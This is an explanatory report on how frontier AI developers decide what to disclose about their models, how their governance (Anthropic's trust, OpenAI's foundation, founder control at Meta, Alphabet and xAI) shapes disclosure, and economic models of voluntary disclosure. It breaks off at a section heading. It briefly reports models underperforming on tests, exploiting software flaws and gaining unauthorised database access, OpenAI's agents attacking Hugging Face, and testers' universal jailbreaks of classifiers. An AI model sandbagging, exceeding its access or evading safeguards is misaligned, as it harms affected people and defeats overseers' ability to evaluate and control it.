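# How AI companies decide what to disclose, and who checks them

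## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide most of what outsiders learn about them. They publish technical reports on new models, safety policies, usage statistics and, occasionally, accounts of something that went wrong. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have made some of this disclosure compulsory. The rest is self-chosen disclosure, which is information that a company publishes without a legal duty and in as much detail as it chooses.

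The common term for such a company is frontier developer, meaning one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The cutoff for "near" is a convention, and each law sets its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of outside inspection, includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of ability tests. A model that qualifies this year will therefore stop qualifying as newer ones leave it further behind. Under this definition, a business that only puts another company's model into its own product is not a frontier developer, however many customers it has, because it does not control what the model can do.

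OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and CTV News reported that the company also counted more than two million businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, put its Gemini app at 1 billion users in October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells heavily to business and publishes no count of users. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) found 11,900 customers above $100,000 in the company's share prospectus. Meta last gave a user total for its assistant, Meta AI, in May 2025, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

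Even user counts, about the simplest fact a company could give, are hard to compare or check. OpenAI reports weekly users, while Google reports monthly users. In May 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower, applying one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google announced 900 million. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers acknowledged that a person who has several accounts or clears their browser's cookies can be counted more than once. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Google and OpenAI hold the logs that would settle both this question and the discrepancy over Gemini.

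### Five kinds of information

In 2023 a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton drew up 100 indicators of how open a company was about its main model. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), about a third of them covered how the company built the model, a third covered the model itself, and a third covered its use by customers and other businesses. These categories still include most of what a buyer might ask, but they include little about models that a company runs but does not sell, or about its accidents and intentions. By 2026, much of what outsiders most want to know concerns those subjects.

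A company knows what data it trained a model on, who prepared the data and how much computing power the training used. Someone who only uses the finished product can learn almost none of this. Companies already disclosed little of it in 2023. OpenAI had announced that it would not disclose most aspects of GPT-4, then its flagship model, and most of the ten companies that the Stanford-led team examined did not reveal how much copyrighted work they had used in training.

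Outsiders can learn more about what a model can do, since anyone with an account can test a public one, but the company has still seen far more. Brundage and colleagues note that published results rarely include the precise conditions of a test or good reason to think the results hold in other settings, and that readers usually cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Developers have good reason to withhold some details, such as how a model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A capable model may also perform below its real ability during a test, a problem that Brundage and colleagues expect to grow. An outsider who sees only the model's answers has little evidence for judging whether this has happened, while the developer can at least examine the training record and the model's internal workings.

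AI companies have a nearly complete record of how people use their models, and to what effect, because the conversations run on the companies' own computers. They release only part of it. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts the growth of weekly users on each continent relative to that continent's own level in July 2023. It shows that growth was fastest in Africa and Asia, but not how many people use ChatGPT in either, and a region that starts with very few users can grow quickly in relative terms while remaining a small market. It is even harder for outsiders to learn how the models affect people. Some of the harms that Brundage and colleagues want inspectors to cover, such as dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm, would probably show up in conversation logs well before they showed up in public statistics.

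Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to do AI research. A developer may use a model this way before selling it, or may never sell it, and outsiders can't learn anything about an unreleased model by testing public products. Such a model can still cause harm, because someone could steal it, and if it has access to the company's own systems, it can do damage there.

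Finally, a company knows what has gone wrong and what it plans to do next. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. When that happens in a company's own tests, its staff may be the only people who understand it. The company's plans are even more private. They include how much computing power it intends to buy, which abilities it is working towards, and how much of its research it will hand over to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this handover the core of the business, with AI systems doing the work of producing better AI systems, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

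### Disclosure, verification and authority

An AI company can publish information, give it to a regulator, or show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. How much it can safely reveal depends on the audience. Anything in a public report is also available to competitors and criminals. A regulator can receive more, though it needs staff who understand the material. An auditor can in principle have access to nearly everything, including internal records and staff, provided it discloses only its conclusions. Companies already accept this sort of arrangement with their accountants, possible buyers, and the security firms they hire to try to break into their networks.

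The case for the confidential route rests on a problem Brundage and colleagues describe: a company has the access needed to judge its own systems but also has an interest in the answer, while independent researchers without that interest usually lack the access. They think publishing more would narrow this gap but not close it, because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Not all of it is confidential, though. The Stanford-led team chose its indicators so that most of them would not conflict with a company's competitive interests, and companies still left many unanswered.

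Disclosure gives the recipient information, but not necessarily the means to verify it or the authority to act on it. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Authority is the power to make the company act differently, for example by delaying a release or ordering it to withdraw a model. An auditor may be able to verify a great deal without having any authority over the company, and a regulator with ample authority may have too little information to know when to use it. Disclosure also doesn't mean that a company behaves well. Under the Stanford-led scoring, a company that admitted to paying its workers less than a living wage would still earn the point for disclosing it.

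Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can disclose a plan nobody has verified or has the authority to stop. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed to offer shares to the public, describes the company's finances, its unusual governance and, if Mowshowitz reads it correctly, its intention to have AI improve AI. The cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". An outside accountant must audit the annual accounts, and a company that misleads investors can expect lawsuits, but those safeguards protect people who buy shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales in the United States, can delay the offering but has no say over the research plan, and no one has to check whether that plan is safe.

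Most of what follows in later sections concerns four instruments:

- A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.
- A safety framework is a developer's standing document on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.
- An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that a model caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or escaped its limits.
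- An outside audit is a check of a company's claims and practices by an independent body with access to non-public information.

Developers write their own system cards and safety frameworks, and usually their own incident reports. System cards also often cite tests by other organisations, and British and American government testers have found problems before release that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer giving outsiders access to non-public information can have considerable influence over when they test, what they look at and how much of it they publish.

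### From model cards to binding law

The oldest of these instruments is the system card, which began as the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a short document accompany every trained model. It would list the model's intended uses and give separate test results for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. The worry at the time was software such as face analysis, which could work well on average but badly for some people. Developers of general-purpose models later adopted the form, and the card grew from a page or two into a report that can run past a hundred pages. Nobody can state the intended uses of a chatbot with a billion users in a few lines, as a maker can for a face-analysis tool, and the modern system card is closer to an argument that the model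 is safe enough to release.

Governments first asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made such commitments to the White House, and eight more joined in September. They promised to test models before release with help from outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of unreleased models. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new release, covering its abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses. By October nine of the ten companies in the Stanford-led index had signed up.

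The commitments that dealt with particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The reporting promise covered public releases, so companies did not have to report on models they kept internal. They faced no penalty for failing to meet the commitments, which they presented as a temporary measure until regulation covered the same issues.

A second round came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including China's Zhipu AI and firms from the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea. Each agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit,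 in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published documents of this type, and the Seoul commitments made them an expectation for the industry.

Signatories promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were to share the fuller detail in those cases with trusted parties, including their home governments. This is a sensible way to separate what the public needs from what an expert needs, but each company decided for itself when the exception applied, and the commitments named no one who could overrule it.

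Binding rules followed quickly. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, the same year, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers explain California's approach as a response to a dilemma about evidence. Legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The state responded by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies the means to check it. Developers therefore remain the main source of the evidence the state will use to judge them.

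## Who controls the companies and decides what they disclose

In the United States, a company whose shares are not publicly traded has no general duty to tell the public about its products, research or plans. It must comply with specific demands, such as a regulator's subpoena or a court order, and the new laws on frontier AI add a few more requirements. Consumer law forbids it to deceive customers but seldom requires it to disclose information. Its investors get the information they negotiate for, usually in confidence.

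Selling shares to the public changes this, and most of the leading American developers have now done so. Alphabet and Meta have traded publicly for years. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Anthropic listed on 19 November in the largest share sale on record, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private, although Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of its recent restructuring, cites reports of an offering in 2027 or sooner.

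### What investors are entitled to know

A listed company must disclose material facts to its investors. American courts call a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the resulting lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation would count toward materiality, but the harm to everyone else would count only as far as it affected the share price.

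A company has no ongoing duty to disclose information just because it is material. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. The standard for a prospectus is stricter, because buyers can sue if it omits a required fact.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much this regime can make a company disclose, even about its plans for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the prospectus revealed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI, as a private company, has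 no duty to publish equivalent figures.

The prospectus contains much less about danger. Anthropic warns in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, as an ordinary business matter. He thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear costs for safety. The form may partly explain this. It covers finances, risks to the investment, lawsuits, pay and ownership, but has no heading for dangerous-capability tests, internal deployment or near misses, so a company has to include them only where they are material.

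Annual reports update the same categories. In theirs, Alphabet and Meta warn in general terms that AI products could cause harm, attract regulation and damage the companies' reputations, but they do not say how likely they think these risks are. In recent years Alphabet has also combined the cost of developing its general AI models with other central expenses, so outsiders cannot work out what its laboratory, Google DeepMind, spends. Anthropic's first annual report is due in 2027.

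OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and which benefits and harms to report. He describes the report as annual and public, but Delaware's statute requires only a statement to shareholders at least every two years, which the company need not publish unless its charter or bylaws require it.

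Anthropic publishes a public benefit report and promises to do so every year. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Anthropic chose the five goals it assesses itself against, including that AI safety becomes a universal practice and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. The disclosure is voluntary, although the company's legal form prompts it.

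### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Control of Anthropic rests mostly with the holders of two shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else put to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

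The public buys Class A shares, which together can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic warns that their votes will usually make no difference to the result, whatever the question. Even so, the price opened 34% above the offer on the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic also reserves a class of shares with almost no votes mainly for strategic business partners, which include Amazon and Google.

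The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling vote. That vote lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Founder-friendly stock is now common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic departs from the pattern by giving the board majority to people with no money in the company.

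On paper, the trust can therefore overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on disclosure by electing directors who would order the company to publish more and removing any it had elected who refused. When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and stressed that trustees hold no equity.

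Mowshowitz doubts that the check is as strong as it looks. He reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who receive a special class of voting stock, side with them. He also thinks the trust is better suited to good governance than to AI safety. The four current trustees' backgrounds in global health, national security policy, economics and physics lend this some support. They may be very good at spotting a conflict of interest but would probably need expert help to know which test results to ask for.

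The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There is no public record of the trust, or the directors it appointed, forcing Amodei to disclose something against his wishes. Such a dispute could have happened in private, or the trustees may never have wanted more disclosure than management did.

### OpenAI's foundation and its agreement with California

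OpenAI's board is the only one among these companies to have dismissed its chief executive. In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full legal authority to remove him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

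A year later OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California had a say. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped the proposal and agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a new public benefit corporation.

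Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's approval for any change to its mission, any sale of its material assets and almost any new stock that votes on directors. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its 26% stake in the business. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

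On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can even halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

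The agreement gives the attorney general far more information than the public gets. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of foundation directors must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations before those meetings. It must also give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and the state can hire experts to review the proposed change at the foundation's expense. A San Francisco court decides disputes between the parties over the agreement's terms.

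The public gets a report at least once a year that demonstrates the company's "progress toward its mission". The agreement doesn't require that report to cover incidents, delayed releases or the committee's decisions, so OpenAI mostly decides what goes in it. The attorney general recorded that he was "expressly and solely relying" on information from OpenAI in giving the state's consent. He can pursue the company for false information only if he discovers it.

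In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance clause by clause. It could only presume compliance with six of the first eighteen clauses, because too little information was public to confirm it. One of the six concerned the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval. OpenAI had to give that contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security". OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, which was due around the end of October.

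The coalition also found no evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is stronger evidence than the lack of published staff lists because it shows how he understands the roles of the two organizations.

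*OpenAI Report Card*, another assessment by critics, marks the first anniversary of the agreement and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but did not fulfill their intent. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are in effect supervising themselves. The other two are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was appointed in September, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. The critics also list conflicts of interest, including Altman's personal stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

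The board overlap and the stakes are the assessment's most solid findings. Its claim that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission is more doubtful, because the agreement preserves the mission as written in the foundation's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rated the company compliant on that clause.

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee has real power. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He reported no resistance from the company. But the public learned this from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and does not know the dates or the reasons. The public also does not know whether the committee had any part in the decisions made before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July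 2026.

The foundation could presumably make the company publish more, at least through its power over the directors, but there is no public example of it doing so against Altman's wishes. Outside authorities have been more willing to use their legal powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, served OpenAI and Anthropic with legal demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Legal demands like the commission's can override a chief executive, but the documents go to officials, and the public may see them only if a case reaches court.

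### Meta, Alphabet and xAI

Meta has no comparable check on its founder. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and at the time of the 2025 annual meeting he held about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The board can formally order more disclosure, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace its members.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held slightly more than half the votes at the end of 2024, while Sundar Pichai runs the company. Together the founders could insist on more openness even if Pichai disagreed, but they have not publicly done so. In 2024, proposals for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI failed in shareholder votes at both Alphabet and Meta. Control of both companies is so concentrated that outside investors could not have passed the proposals alone.

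Google DeepMind does much of Alphabet's most advanced AI work. It is a unit of Alphabet and has no public shareholders of its own. Its founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, therefore answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet makes the final decision on what the laboratory publishes.

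xAI's position changed twice in about a year. It merged with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. Musk founded SpaceX, runs it, and held a large majority of its votes before it went public. SpaceX's listing gives investors a claim to material facts about xAI, but a problem that would be material to a separate AI company may not be material to a much larger group that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. No shareholder or director is known to have obtained a disclosure from xAI that Musk opposed.

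### What founders say about their own power

In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such consequential decisions. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied. Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for supporting regulation. Eleven months later, Anthropic filed for a listing that gives its founders the controlling vote on most matters. He could fairly answer that selling ordinary voting shares would have given power to investors, who are also unelected. He could also fairly say that the trust's board majority limits the founders' vote, although the public has no part in choosing the trustees.

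In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but it has never held such an election. In June 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. Five months later the board fired him, but he returned within a week. Altman has no controlling share like Zuckerberg's, so his power depends on the loyalty of staff and investors, which no agreement with an attorney general regulates.

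OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* calls on Congress to require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law would reduce Altman's discretion. Until Congress passes one, OpenAI can support some outside authority over itself while still deciding most of what it publishes.

Hassabis has argued for a joint international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a body resembling the United Nations to oversee both. He has less formal power than the other two to act on his views, because he would need Alphabet's consent to put Google DeepMind under outside supervision.

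*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, whatever their structure. The delays Kolter described are a reason to doubt that this is always true, since postponing a release normally costs a company revenue. Lévesque's scepticism is harder to answer on disclosure, because although Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all called for outside oversight, none of their companies has given an outside body the power to decide what it must publish.

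## Why companies disclose some facts and withhold others

AI companies disclose mainly when they expect to gain from it, because few outsiders can order them to publish. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the late 1970s, mostly for ordinary goods. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, almost every seller reveals what it knows, including sellers of bad products. AI companies reveal far less, partly because they don't meet all of those conditions.

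### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a merchant who sells sealed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The merchant knows how many are in each box and may withhold the number but not lie about it. If the merchant promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the merchant promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The merchant therefore does best to state the exact number, even with no competitors and no repeat customers.

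The same reasoning applies to a whole market, where economists call it unravelling. Suppose AI companies were spread evenly along a safety scale from 0 to 100, and each knew its own score. Outsiders know the spread but not which company has which score. They value a company that publishes at its true score, and a silent company at the average for all silent companies. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain.

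Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them might as well disclose everything, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The result holds only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something.

If companies always disclosed the quality of their products voluntarily, governments would need laws against lying but none requiring disclosure. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin survey the research and conclude that companies often withhold this information. Highly ranked hospitals tend to advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing, and restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulations required it.

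### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modeled what companies disclose when disclosure has drawbacks, such as the expense of producing evidence or the advantage it gives to rivals. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents a simple version of the model, which also works on the safety scale.

Suppose that publishing its score lowers a company's value by 10 points, and let t be the score at which publishing becomes worthwhile. A company that scores t ends up with t − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, outsiders value it at the average score of the silent companies, which is t/2 because their scores are spread evenly between 0 and t. The two options are worth the same at the threshold, so t − 10 = t/2 and t = 20. A company scoring 30 would publish, because it would end up with 20 instead of 10. A company scoring 15 would stay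 silent, because it would end up with 10 instead of 5.

If publishing costs c, companies publish only scores above 2c. Doubling the cost therefore doubles the range of scores they withhold, and at a cost of 50 no company publishes. When a company scoring 18 and one scoring 2 both withhold their scores, outsiders value them the same and can't tell the poor company from the terrible one.

The companies would do better as a group if none of them published. Outsiders value them at 50 on average whether or not they publish, but when publishing takes 10 points from a company, four-fifths of them publish, and the average company ends up with 42. An industry therefore has some reason to keep expectations of disclosure low, even though its safest members gain by publishing.

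Disclosure also depends on how rivals would respond. Smith notes that companies tend to publish good news that would make rivals cut back and withhold good news that would encourage rivals to expand. A high score on a public test can win customers from a rival, while the training method behind that score could help the rival catch up. This would help explain why AI companies advertise what their models can do and say much less about how they built them.

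### When some companies have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts whose release would not affect the company's earnings. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether the company has any evidence. A company with a bad test result can then pass for one that never ran the test.

Imagine 200 companies, of which 100 have never tested their models. They have nothing to publish, and their true scores average 50. The other 100 know their scores, which lie evenly along the scale, and can publish for free. If those below t stay silent, there are t of them, and they average t/2. The silent group then contains 100 + t companies. A company at the threshold gains nothing either way, so its own score must equal the silent group's average:

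t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t = 10,000, so t is about 41.

About 41 companies with bad results therefore stay silent alongside 100 that have no results. Outsiders know this, so they value every silent company at 41 rather than 50. This hurts the untested companies, because they cannot prove that they have nothing to hide. Even if only one company in ten lacked evidence, tested companies below about 24 would still stay silent. If half lacked evidence and publishing also lowered a company's value by 10 points, the threshold would rise to about 52.

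A company knows how much computing power it used to train a model, so if it withholds the figure, it probably does so because disclosure would hurt it. But it may not know whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. If a law requires companies to run a particular test, outsiders know that a result should exist and can treat silence about it as suspicious. A law that only requires companies to publish whatever results they have may backfire by giving them a reason not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

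### How far AI companies meet the conditions

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, including that quality has a single dimension, that customers all want the same thing and that they draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. Few of these assumptions hold for AI companies and their customers.

Claims about AI safety are also hard to check. Grossman's result applies only to claims that a third party can easily verify, such as the weight of a diamond. His counterexample is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague. A company's claim that its model is safe is also too vague to verify, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind it unless the company lets an auditor in. Better measurement would encourage companies to disclose more, even if disclosure remained costly. Richardson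 (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later finding by Verrecchia that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information harms them more.

Grossman suggests a warranty for qualities that are too expensive to verify. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down. If the manufacturer refuses to cover breakdowns, buyers can infer that the car is poorly built. An AI company could similarly offer to pay for ordinary failures. But it could not credibly offer to cover a catastrophe that cost more than its total assets, and the victims might have no contract with it.

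AI safety has no common scale. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more valuable to a security firm and more worrying to a regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues for withholding information when a company is unsure what its audience wants. Price competition can also discourage disclosure. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when products differ in several ways and customers have different tastes, even a high-quality company may prefer to say nothing, although disclosure is free. Information that lets customers compare products can make them more willing to switch, which pushes prices down.

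Perhaps the biggest problem is that the people most at risk from an AI model are often not its customers. Unravelling depends on customers paying less or going elsewhere when a company stays silent, and they will do that only if the silence concerns a quality they care about. A business that buys a coding assistant wants the code to work, but it has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital.

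Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies focused on business customers disclose considerably more than those focused on consumers, which fits the idea that companies disclose more when buyers demand it. But Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies reveal least about.

Many customers will not notice when a company withholds a fact. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their hospital is above average when it publishes no score. Similarly, few ChatGPT users could name a safety test that OpenAI ought to have reported. Companies may also hesitate to publish facts that reflect badly on the whole industry. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful, because it would have reduced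 demand for every brand. An AI company with the best safety record would face the same problem if publishing the record showed customers how dangerous even the safest models were.

Companies can report selectively because even attentive readers can absorb only so much. Milgrom also modelled a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one they heard, so they are not fooled, but they learn less than they would from full disclosure. This assumption protects the buyer only if they know how many facts there are. An AI company can run as many tests as it likes, and readers of its report cannot count the ones it left out.

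### Arguments for leaving the choice to companies

AI companies spend billions of dollars developing methods that a rival could copy for much less. If they had to publish those methods, they would have less reason to invest in new ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that even details about computing power can reveal a company's research strategy, or show well before release that it is training a new model. They think companies can avoid most of this harm by publishing broad summaries or briefly delaying the details. Trade secrecy is harder to justify for safety methods, because the public benefits when rivals copy them.

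Openness and security conflict most directly over safeguards. An exact description of how a company detects dangerous requests would help people evade detection. Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models could use the information the same way. Test results can be sensitive too. If a company reports that a model is unusually good at planning cyberattacks, criminals learn which model to use.

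But secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who would report them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A company can also publish how often a safeguard failed in testing without publishing the technique that beat it. Attackers can learn something from the failure rate, but much less than from the technique.

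Disclosure could also speed up competition. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed that it had shifted a large amount of computing power to internal use, rivals might feel they had to accelerate their own automated research. But silence may not slow rivals down, because without reliable figures they may overestimate how far ahead the company is and race harder.

Companies know their own systems better than any legislator does, but that expertise does not give them a reason to publish what they know. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and agility. They also warn that AI systems change so quickly that even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A law that listed particular tests might soon require companies to report on the wrong ones. It could instead require them to report what they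 tested for, why they chose those tests and what they found, which would not go out of date so quickly.

Companies also fear that outsiders will punish them for being candid. A company that reports a near miss may face bad headlines, lawsuits and an investigation, while a careless rival that reports nothing looks safer. Dranove and Jin describe sellers that hesitate to publish even strong results because they may have to publish again in a worse year.

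Companies can reasonably fear that admitting a problem will hurt them, but this is a weaker argument against compulsory disclosure than against voluntary disclosure, because a company loses less by admitting a problem if its rivals must admit theirs. Candour also has some benefits. Smith notes that managers publish bad news more often than the standard models can explain, possibly to earn a reputation for frankness or to avoid being sued for hiding it.

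### Arguments against company discretion

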